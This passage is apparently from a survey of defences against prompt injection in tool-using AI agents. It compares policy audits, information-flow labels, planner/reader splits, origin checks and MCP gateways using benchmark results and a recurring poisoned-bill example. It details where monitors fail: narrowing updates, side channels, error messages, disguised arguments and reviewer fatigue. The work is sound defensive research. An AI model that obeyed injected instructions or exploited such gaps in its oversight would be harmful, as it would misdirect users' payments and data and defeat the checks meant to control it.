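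In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) measured the drawbacks of such advance restrictions. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a plan that lists which tools the task needs, which argument values the request already determines, and which steps must come first. Code then checks each call against the plan in about six microseconds. Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o on 76 tasks and counted an attack as stopped if this check flagged its first malicious call.

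| What the audit checks | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection, and each further check added less security while interfering more with ordinary tasks. At least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Shavit reduced this interference by exempting tools that only read the user's own data, since an attacker gains nothing from a search of the inbox until the agent sends or changes something. With that exemption, the audit of tools and arguments flagged 25.4% of ordinary tasks, and 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step, the same share as without the exemption. Fetching a web page was not exempt, because the page's address can carry data out.

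These figures describe an agent easier to attack than current ones. When Shavit ran a live pilot with GPT-5.2 and no defence, none of the 20 attacks succeeded, so the pilot could not show what the audit adds. The replays also assume that a blocked agent gives up, although a real one might find another way to complete the task or the attack.

A plan can also leave blanks for values that the agent will look up later. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the contract never changes during the task. For the bill, the contract could state that the agent may make one payment, to the account given as the payee in that file. The account number is still unknown, but the contract fixes where it must come from. When the agent proposes the payment, the system works out from its records which account the contract permits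 and refuses any other. It also plants unique decoy values in untrusted content, at points that no permitted route should touch. If a decoy appears in a proposed action, it reveals that the agent used information the user never endorsed.

On five of six benchmarks, no attack on APEX succeeded, and on the sixth 0.56% did. The developers' adaptive attacks also failed. The contract does not prevent harms that stay within what the user authorised. *APEX* gives the example of an email reply whose content an attacker controls. Another example would be an altered account number in the bill's payee field, because under the contract the agent must pay whoever that field names.

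### Policies that change as the task unfolds

Xiang and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to fix a policy at the start of a task. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing cannot list the files it will need, because the first log determines which file to open next. A user who asks the agent to invite a new colleague to the Slack channels listed in an email does not supply the colleague's name or the channels. In such tasks the policy has to expand based on what the agent reads, which may come from an attacker.

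Progent tries to allow the growth and control it. A model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. After each tool call, the policy can change in three steps:

1. A model decides whether this kind of call could justify an update. It sees the call but not the result, so injected text cannot affect this decision.
2. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. At this point injected text can affect the proposal.
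3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares the old and new policies.

Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows, and let $P'$ be the proposed replacement. If

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it counts as an expansion and needs approval. Exchanging one permitted payee for another is an expansion even though the number of payees stays the same, because the new policy allows a payment that the old one blocked. Between approvals, the permissions can therefore only shrink:

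$$A(P_0)\supseteq A(P_1)\supseteq A(P_2)\supseteq\dots$$

The proof is sound, but it covers less than it may seem to. If the first policy allows the agent only to read the bill, the update that permits the payment is an expansion. The solver can detect the expansion, but not whether the account in the bill belongs to the electricity company or a fraudster. If the first policy instead allows payments to any account, because the right one is not yet known, a poisoned bill can lead to a new policy that allows only the attacker's account. This update is a narrowing, so it needs no approval, even though it still permits the attacker's payment and blocks the genuine one.

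In their 2025 paper, Shi, He and colleagues claimed that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, without a loss of utility. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. These headline figures come from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically. The solver had no influence on the outcome, so the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies when faced with fixed attacks. The other settings show what approval adds:

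| How Progent handles updates | Attack success rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No updates after the first policy | 2.5% |
| Accepts every update | 1.0% |
| Accepts narrowings, refuses expansions | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, perhaps because AgentDojo hardly tests updates. According to Xiang and colleagues, only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. The same limitation applies to the Progent paper's finding that only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval. An agent that debugs software or works through a to-do list would probably ask for approval far more often.

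Xiang and colleagues object that Progent passes unrestricted outside text to the model that writes its permission updates, so an attacker can target that model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists the same weakness. The objection is decisive when Progent accepts every update, but when it refuses updates that expand permissions, a manipulated model can at most choose among permissions the agent already has.

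Xiang and colleagues propose, as a general remedy, that a model should judge only a structured description of the requested change, not the raw text behind it. Shavit tested something close to this. A reasoning model reviewed the calls that the audit had flagged, and was given the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results. When the audit checked tools and arguments and exempted reading, the reviewer released 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, and the share of ordinary tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. In the bill example, a reviewer without access to the file cannot check whether the account number came from it. The attacker's text can also still reach the reviewer if the agent copied it into a call's arguments.

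A monitor can instead react whenever the agent reads something untrusted. In the formal model of *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), the monitor keeps a set of permitted tools. Trusted input can add tools to the set, and reading untrusted content removes any that are on a predefined list. The wording of that content cannot affect the monitor's decision, because the monitor does not interpret text. But if send_money is on the list, opening the bill removes the permission to pay it, and the user has to grant it again.

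### Policies learned from past behaviour

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy from records of normal use. During a trial period, people give the agent only legitimate work. AgentGuardian then groups similar tool arguments, turns each group into a pattern, and records the usual working hours, the length of inputs and the order of tool calls. After the trial, it raises an alarm or stops the agent when a call departs from the recorded behaviour.

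AgentGuardian was tested on a research assistant and an IT support agent, with 60 trial runs for each. It caught 18 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate ones. With only 20 attacks, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Another 7.5% of legitimate runs failed because the model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian stopped those as well.

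Nobody has to write rules by hand, and injected text cannot change them later. However, the method assumes that the trial period was free of attacks, and it treats rare actions as wrong. It can also generalise too far. With ten trial runs, the learned pattern for one tool accepted any text. The paper's example of a finished policy is supposed to limit a researcher agent to two folders, but as printed it contains an extra alternative that accepts any text file whose path has no spaces. A human reviewer could catch this only by reading the pattern closely.

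To all of these systems, a genuine first bill from a new supplier looks the same as a bill with a fraudster's account number. Both contain an unfamiliar account in an untrusted file. The designs differ in how they treat it:

| Design | When it sets the policy | Whether the policy writer reads untrusted content | Unfamiliar account in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Before the task | No | Blocks it if the policy contains a list of payees, otherwise allows it |
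| Shavit's audit | Before the task | No | Allows it, since the plan leaves looked-up values open |
| APEX | Before the task, with blanks | No | Allows it if the contract takes the payee from the bill |
| Progent | Before the task, with updates | Yes, for updates | Asks for approval, or allows it if the first policy left the payee open |
| AgentGuardian | After a trial period | Not if the trial was clean | Blocks it unless it fits a learned pattern |

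### A test that assumes the model obeys the attacker

If a monitor works as intended, its protection should not depend on how easily the model is manipulated. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) tested this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents had 13 tasks and 12 tools, some of which changed industrial settings or ran commands. Each combination of model and defence faced 156 attacks. A separate program, using no input from the defence, checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

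The study compares four increasingly strict monitors. The first checks only whether the tool is on a list. The second adds simple checks on arguments, and the third makes those checks harder to evade. The fourth permits only what the specific task needs and also restricts where confidential data can go. The study measured how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attack succeeded.

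| Monitor | Proposed, 1.5B | Succeeded, 1.5B | Proposed, 7B | Succeeded, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| List of tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Permissions for the task | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The models obeyed the attacker at about the same rate behind every monitor, so the drop in successful attacks came from the monitors. The attacks that got past the strictest monitor all belonged to one task, in which 2 of the 12 attacks succeeded with the smaller model and all 12 with the larger. The user had asked for a report on pressure readings, and the attacker wanted the report to contain a false statement. The policy had to allow the agent to write the report, and it had no rule for checking whether the contents were true.

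The simple and hardened checks look equally good in the table because these attackers did not disguise their arguments. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran the monitors alone against 33 disguised variants, the simple checks let through 18, the hardened checks six and the task-specific permissions one. Reviewers therefore need to examine a monitor's code as carefully as its policy.

The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks both with and without the strictest monitor. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71% with the monitor, because it stopped many of the model's own errors.

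Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the low success rates are partly a result of the design. The strictest monitor's permissions are identical to the list of authorised actions that the judging program uses, so the policy is perfect by construction. Real policies have gaps, and in a simulation of a model that always obeys the attacker, average harm on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 0.69 with a complete policy to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent. For the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack, including those on the report. But the attacks were static, and the same combination let 10% through with the smaller model.

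### Human approval and its limits

A rule cannot settle the case of a false report or an unfamiliar payee, but most of these systems can refer such cases to a person. Xiang and colleagues consider such referrals unavoidable for some requests, however good the model. If a user asks for a summary of all urgent emails, only the user knows what counts as urgent.

People who face many such requests stop reading them. Tsai and Bagdasarian point to phone permissions, which users often grant too freely so they can get on with using an app. They expect policies tailored to the task to result in fewer and better-timed requests, but they did not test this with users.

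Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the effect. In their model, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful request is

$$h=0.9\times\max(0.3,\;1-0.3L)\times0.93^{k}$$

where $L$ is the average number of requests per ordinary task, which stands for fatigue, and $k$ is the number of earlier attempts and requests in the same attack. At $L=0.6$, the reviewer catches the first harmful request 74% of the time. If an attacker can make the agent ask ten times, the chance that at least one request gets through is 99.8%. Fatigue makes this worse but is not the root of it. A tireless reviewer who always catches 90% would still let at least one of ten through 65% of the time.

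The formula's numbers are assumed rather than measured from real reviewers, so the simulation is useful mainly for comparing arrangements. With human review and no monitor, an agent that always obeyed the attacker eventually carried out a severe action in every run. Automatic refusal after the first request cut this to 17% but lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by about four percentage points. Human review worked much better behind the strictest monitor, but only when it covered the right actions. Sending only the most dangerous tools to a reviewer did not help, because the monitor had already stopped every harmful use of them. Sending even minor changes to the reviewer once the agent had read untrusted content reduced successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7% and produced about one review request for every two ordinary tasks.

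The simulated reviewer can recognise a harmful request when paying attention, but a customer often can't if the request shows only an account number and an amount, both copied from the bill. An approval request therefore needs to include information that the bill's author does not control, such as whether the customer has paid this account before.

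## Formal trust boundaries between instructions and data

A reference monitor checks a payment after the model has read the bill. In another family of designs, the component that chooses the agent's actions can read only certain inputs, and the system tracks where each value came from. Untrusted text can then supply data for a step in the agent's plan, but it can't add a step.

Narisetty and colleagues connect these designs to two rules that Kenneth Biba published in 1977 for protecting data against improper changes. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, and the rules are:

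- A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data.
- A program may not change anything above its current level.

Let $i(A)$ be the agent's level, $i(d)$ the level of some data $d$, and $i(a)$ the level that an action $a$ requires. Reading $d$ changes the agent's level to

$$i(A)\leftarrow\min\big(i(A),\,i(d)\big)$$

and the agent may carry out $a$ only if $i(A)\ge i(a)$. A banking assistant starts at the high level and drops to the low level when it opens the bill. A payment requires the high level, so the rules block it, even if the bill is genuine. The only way to raise the level again is endorsement, in which a trusted source such as the user vouches for the data. An agent that relies on a single model would therefore lose most of its permissions as soon as it opened its first outside file.

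### A planner and a reader

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, divides the work between two models. The planner can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. Only the reader drops to the low trust level, so the agent can process untrusted text without losing its permission to call tools.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's report and send the summary to Alice, a colleague.

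1. The planner calls the tool that opens the report. Ordinary software stores the text under the name `var0` and shows the planner only that name.
2. The planner tells the reader to summarise `var0`. The software stores the answer as `var1`.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with Alice as the recipient and `var1` as the message. The software substitutes the summary just before the message goes out.

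If the report contains a command to send the user's files to a stranger, the reader may try to obey it, but it can only write text. The planner never reads that text, so the command does not lead it to call another tool.

### Plans that outside text cannot change

A planner can also write the whole plan before any tool runs, as in two systems that Ji and colleagues describe, IsolateGPT and ACE. In IsolateGPT, a central "hub" model plans the task and separate "spoke" models carry out the steps, each in its own isolated environment. If one spoke tries to use another's tools in a way not in the plan, IsolateGPT raises an alert and asks the user. In ACE, the plan is a program that conventional software runs, and no model chooses any further steps. This isolates the plan completely, but ACE cannot adjust to what a tool returns, and it supports only single-turn requests.

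A fixed plan protects the order of the steps but not the values that pass between them. For example, if the user asks the agent to send a summary of a report to the contact named in it, the steps are the same for every report, but whoever wrote the report chooses the recipient.

CaMeL, published in 2025, combines a fixed program with a check on those values. For the original request, its planner might write:

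```
report = read_file("supplier_report")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this report", report)
send_message(to="Alice", body=summary)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It attaches a capability to each value, which records the sources the value came from and who may read it. For example, the summary's capability records that the summary depends on the report. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, also written as code, to the arguments and their capabilities. Xiang and colleagues quote a simplified version of one policy, which allows a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted. In the program above, the name "Alice" comes from the user's request, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient allows the message. If the recipient came from the report, CaMeL would need the user's approval to send the message.

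In its developers' 2025 tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues list CaMeL as using 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The seven-point drop in completed tasks is modest for that level of protection, although independent tests with other models have found much larger drops.

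### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft system, keeps the separate reader but lets the planner choose its steps one at a time. It uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent combines data, and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method formally.

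The labels form a lattice. This means that they have an order, written $\sqsubseteq$, from less to more restrictive, and that any two labels have a join, written $\sqcup$, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

The two integrity labels are trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$), with $T\sqsubseteq U$. Their join is $T\sqcup U=U$, so anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both.

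Labels can only become more restrictive as data accumulates. After a few tool calls, an ordinary agent's whole context would be untrusted, and the software would have to block most actions. FIDES prevents this by hiding a value in a variable whenever the value's label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context. The planner might see an email's date, for example, but not its body. The planner can open a variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label and it loses permissions, as under Biba's first rule.

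RTBAS, another system from 2025, addresses the same problem by estimating which parts of the context influenced an action and joining only their labels. It bases the estimate on a model acting as a judge and a measure of the agent's attention. This blocks fewer legitimate actions, and Narisetty and colleagues give its utility loss as about 2%. But if the estimate misses an untrusted source that influenced the action, the label will be wrong, as will any decision based on it.

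### A worked example

Suppose the user now asks the agent to send Alice one summary of both the supplier's report and the team's meeting notes. The labels are as follows.

| Value | Source | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The supplier | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Notes | The team's own files | Trusted | The user, Alice and Bob |
| Summary | Report and notes | Untrusted | The user, Alice and Bob |
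| Recipient | The user's request | Trusted | Everyone |

The summary takes the more restrictive label in each column. It is untrusted because the report is untrusted, and outsiders may not read it because they may not read the notes.

A suitable policy for the messaging tool requires that the decision to send comes from a trusted context, that the recipient is trusted, and that the recipient is allowed to read the message. The message itself can be untrusted. All three conditions hold here because the planner has read only the user's request and the names of variables, the user specified Alice as the recipient, and Alice is allowed to read the notes.

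An attacker who controls the report cannot change the recipient, because nothing in the report reaches the planner or the recipient argument. The attacker also cannot make the reader fetch more files, because the reader has no tools. But the reader processes the attacker's text, so the attacker can make it leave out a price rise, misquote the meeting notes or add a link to a fraudulent website. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send anyone a summary of an outside document.

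If the user had named Carol, who isn't allowed to read the notes, the third condition would block the message. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, which allows a message if either the decision to send it is trusted or every recipient is allowed to read it. The message to Carol would then go out, since a user who asks for it in a trusted context presumably means it. The rule still stops an injection from leaking the notes to an outsider, but it doesn't stop the user from leaking them by mistake.

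### What the guarantees cover

FIDES provably enforces a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the agent's data that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets, written $d_1=_L d_2$. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the actions the agent takes. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_L g(d_2)$$

If the same actions run on two versions of the data that differ only in their secrets, an outsider sees the same result. The agent therefore never copies a secret directly into something an outsider can read. Integrity labels work the same way, so with a suitable policy, untrusted text cannot directly supply a payment's recipient.

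This guarantee depends on Costa and colleagues' assumptions that the user's messages, the model, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the data is labelled correctly from the start. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the protection fails even though the proof is still valid.

Costa and colleagues designed their AgentDojo test of FIDES to have nearly perfect labels. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, whereas a company labelling its own data has no list of future attacks to work from. With the test's labels and GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against the full system, but they discounted these after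 reading the transcripts. Across all the agents they tested, they discounted attacks that changed only the text of an answer and actions that the policy allowed. These exclusions are reasonable for a test of the mechanism, but a user who receives a manipulated answer has still been attacked.

Explicit secrecy also ignores what an outsider can infer from the agent's actions. Suppose an agent books a meeting room only if it reads in a confidential file that a merger is going ahead. The booking contains no text from the file, but anyone who can see the calendar learns about the merger. A stricter property would cover such leaks, but Costa and colleagues reject it as impractical because the agent could hardly do anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

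This is one kind of side channel. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two others against CaMeL itself, one through an indirect dependency between values and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. It also discusses a timing leak, which CaMeL's implementation reduces.

Errors can leak text out of the system, and they can also let an attacker's text in. When a step fails, a planner often needs to know why before it can try something else. If the error message repeats part of the document, the attacker's text reaches the planner even though every normal route is closed. Ji and colleagues list incomplete isolation among six root causes of the failures they studied, and by looking for it they found a previously unknown vulnerability in one framework. A proof about the design does not rule out such gaps in the software. The 2024 system f-secure came with a proof that untrusted data could not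 compromise it, but Costa and colleagues point out that in practice untrusted data could still influence its plans.

### When the document has to decide

Some tasks cannot keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions. Costa and colleagues call a task "data independent" if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data says. If $S(d)$ is the set of sequences that complete the task when the data is $d$, and $D$ contains all the possible data, the condition is

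$$\bigcap_{d\in D}S(d)\neq\varnothing$$

Sending Alice a summary of a report meets this condition because the same three steps work for any report. The request "Do the tasks on my to-do list" does not meet it because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

The table shows how label checks affected the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o without an attack. The basic agent in the third and fourth columns has no separate reader and hides nothing in variables.

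| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than the basic agent with the same checks in every environment except travel, where many tools are allowed to run even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But a better model cannot recover all of the losses in banking, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to block.

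CaMeL and ACE are less able to adapt because the planner finishes the program before it receives any tool output. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to plot last week's sales and finds that the billing service has moved to a new address. A fixed plan would repeat the failing call instead of looking up the new address, as a useful agent would. The program can include branches for likely problems, but nobody can list every problem in advance, and an attacker who controls what a tool returns may be able to choose which branch runs.

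FIDES can let a small amount of untrusted information through. Take a request to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

1. The software stores the emails in a variable.
2. The reader answers one question about them, whether there is a meeting request, and can output only "yes" or "no".
3. The planner opens that answer and nothing else.
4. If the answer is "yes", the reader extracts the details of the meeting into another variable.
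5. The planner creates the event from that variable.

An attacker can cause a false meeting, but cannot use a "yes" to tell the planner to send money. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$. FIDES can include this limit in the label, so a policy can accept one-bit answers and reject free text. A policy that accepts each answer separately still gives the attacker more influence in a long task, because the bits add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select any of about a million combinations. The AgentDojo tests did not include these restricted answers, so the results in the table do not measure how well they work.

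The bill is difficult for a different reason. Only the account number has to come from the file, and FIDES can have the reader extract it and pass it to the payment tool without showing it to the planner. But a policy that requires a trusted recipient, like CaMeL's rule for send_money, then blocks the payment, while a policy that checks only the decision to pay allows payment to whatever account the file contains.

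### Endorsing data instead of approving actions

The user can resolve such cases. To reduce approval requests, Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and policies that apply, so the planner can look for a route that needs no approval. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a document before opening it. If an email contains ten tasks, a FIDES user who lets the planner open it must then approve ten actions, whereas a PRUDENTIA user can endorse the email once.

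On AgentDojo with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA reduced the total number of requests to the user across completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2. It completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential action. On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and stopped every attack. WASP suits this design unusually well because its tasks are commenting on or upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading anything an attacker wrote.

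These counts assume that the user answers correctly. Endorsement makes each answer matter more, since one mistaken "yes" to a poisoned email makes all of its instructions trusted. Endorsement suits an email that the user has already read, but it is a poor choice for a long document that the user asked the agent to read so that they wouldn't have to.

### Letting selected fields through

AgentSys gives the planner more information than FIDES does by default, in a form the planner chooses in advance. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AGENTSYS* that an ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its context, so an injection can work at any later step. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second and never with the fourth.

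In AgentSys, the main agent must state which fields it expects before it calls a tool. For the bill, these might be a payee, an account number and an amount. A temporary worker model reads the file and returns the completed fields, and the software then discards the worker's context. The worker can call further tools, but if a call could change something, a validator model first compares it with the user's request and the record of earlier calls, without seeing any tool output. If the validator rejects the call, another model removes instruction-like text from the tool result, and the worker tries again.

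Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini and then removed parts of it:

| Version | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| Workers only, without the validator or the cleaning | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Validator and cleaning only, without workers | 62.5% | 8.6% |

Keeping raw tool results out of the main agent's context provided most of the protection. The other parts of the defence mainly restored usefulness by letting a worker recover from a contaminated result instead of stopping.

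However, this boundary is weaker than the one in FIDES. A field that accepts text can hold an attacker's sentence, and the main agent will read it. The worker is also given a list of expected fields, but the software checks only that its answer is a valid JSON object. The validator does not check the main agent's own calls, so AgentSys can pay the bill without the user's help but has no rule to stop a payment to an altered account number.

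### Checking the origin of each value

ROPE, from some of the researchers behind AutoDojo, lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps. It controls only where the important values in a tool call may come from. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, accept three origins that an attacker should be unable to fake:

- the user's request and account identity
- content from a source that the user named, if the platform has authenticated it, such as an email from a verified address
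- the user's own records, such as past transactions

Before deployment, a model lists every tool that can change something, along with its sensitive arguments and a default rule for each, and a person reviews the list. At the start of a task, another model, the router, reads only trusted input and adjusts the rules. For example, if the user says "follow Alice's email", the router can allow values from Alice's authenticated messages. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears whole in a text from a permitted origin. An account number that is only part of a longer number in a trusted record fails this check.

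Adjusting the rules to each request makes a large difference. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn.

| Where sensitive values may come from | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Only the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| The default origins for each argument | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Anything the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| Origins adjusted to the request (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |

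The router in these tests was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agent. With three cheaper routers, attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8% because they relaxed too many rules. Preventing the router from relaxing any default reduced attack success to zero with every router, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper ones.

Ma and colleagues prove that if a rule restricts an argument to certain origins, no value found only in untrusted text can reach it. They also prove that rewording an injection cannot change ROPE's decision on a given value. The proofs assume that the platform reports identities accurately, that the list includes every harmful argument, and that the user's records contain only values from trusted origins. The agent could break the last assumption by copying an account number from a bill into the user's list of payees, and ROPE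 would then accept that number the next time. The rule for writing to a record must therefore be at least as strict as every rule that later relies on the record.

ROPE does not check why the agent chose a value or what a message contains. In one test, the user asked for a summary of an article to be sent to Alice, and the article contained an instruction to send her a link. The agent sent the link in one message and the summary in another. ROPE allowed both because the user had named Alice. A planner that never read the article would not have planned the extra message, although the link could still have appeared in the summary. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the static tests, 21 worked through the content of a permitted call and 23 only changed what the agent told the user. In the other seven, the user had relied entirely on a source the attacker could write to for a sensitive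 value.

One of the AgentDyn tasks is to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The agent found the right account number, but the number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE refused the payment. ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the ordinary tasks that failed, and refusals of this kind account for 83 of them. A rule that accepts values from the user's records would allow the payment if the user had paid the same account before, and would still refuse an account number that an attacker had substituted. However, it would also block payment of the first bill from a new supplier.

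## Agent gateways between agents and their tools

Agents can connect to their tools through an agent gateway, which monitors every agent in one place. Without a gateway, a bank that runs dozens of agents would have to install a monitor such as Progent or ROPE in each one and keep every copy up to date.

Most gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard by which agents discover and call external tools. MCP leaves most security to whoever runs each tool server, and *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes its authorisation scheme as optional and inconsistently adopted. Even where operators use the scheme, it only controls access to a server. *AGENTCAP* (2026) notes that it has no standard way to check the purpose of a single call or the origin of its arguments. MCP also doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, according to *ChainWatch* (2026). A gateway can add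 authorisation, per-call checks and logging without changes to the agents or the tools.

### One payment through a gateway

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a detailed design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design would work as follows for the electricity bill.

1. The agent proposes a call to send_money. The gateway checks the identity of both the agent and the user, then exchanges the user's login token for a narrower one that names them both. The payment server allows only what both of them may do, so an agent with broad permissions can't lend them to a user who has fewer.
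2. The gateway checks that send_money is on the list of tools this agent may use.
3. It sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a policy engine, a separate program that applies written rules. OPA and Cedar are two such engines. The engine allows the call, refuses it or asks for human approval. An approval covers only that exact call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for a different payee.
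4. The call goes to the payment server, which holds the credentials for the bank account. The agent never sees them, so no injection can make it reveal them.
5. When the result comes back, the gateway can limit its size, strip out markup that often hides instructions, and label its source. Some gateways also run a detection model here. Podala Narasimha treats these measures as hygiene that reduces injections without stopping them.
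6. The gateway logs the call and the decision. It also limits how many calls an agent can make, and a sudden run of refusals can alert staff to an attack.

The access-control standard XACML already separated the component that makes a decision from the one that enforces it, as *Mandato* (2026) notes. This separation lets a bank test its rules without running an agent. The rules still need careful review. Podala Narasimha's sample policy requires approval before an agent restarts a production service, and it refuses any request to shut a service down completely. As printed, it also refuses every restart outside production, although the accompanying table makes such actions automatic in development. This error only makes the policy stricter, but it is an example of the drift between policies that Podala Narasimha lists among the remaining risks. The paper does not report attack success rates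 or delays for the design.

Alibaba Cloud has run a gateway in production for eight months, in five regions. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song et al., 2026) describes how the gateway authenticates each caller on the way in and adds the tool's credentials on the way out. The caller's identity determines which tools the agent can list, search for and call. This corresponds to the first two steps above and part of the fourth. The paper describes no rules on arguments, so these permissions have the same weakness as a Progent rule that names only the tool. It measures speed and tool choice but reports no tests against attacks.

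### What a gateway can see

A gateway can inspect tool calls and their results, but not the model's reasoning. It can record that an account number appeared in the text of the bill and later in a payment, but it can't check whether the user asked for a payment unless the agent's software passes on the user's request.

Some gateways read only part of each call. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version of the standard in July that puts the tool's name in a header, outside the request body. A gateway can then authorise calls without opening the body, but the header shows only which tool the agent is calling, such as send_money. A tool's developer can also have selected arguments copied into headers, but the protocol's proposal for these headers excludes decimal numbers, such as an amount of 98.70, and advises against copying personal data. A gateway that checks the payee and the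 amount therefore still has to read the body.

Headers also let a malicious client mislead the gateway by naming one tool in the header and another in the body. The new version requires servers to reject such mismatches, but a gateway can't rely on older servers to do so. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes an example rule that makes agentgateway, an open-source product, refuse any request that doesn't declare the new version.

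The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now self-contained and any copy of a server can handle it. This makes large systems easier to run, but a gateway needs a record of earlier calls to enforce a rule against paying the same bill twice. If a bank runs several copies of its gateway, they need to share that record.

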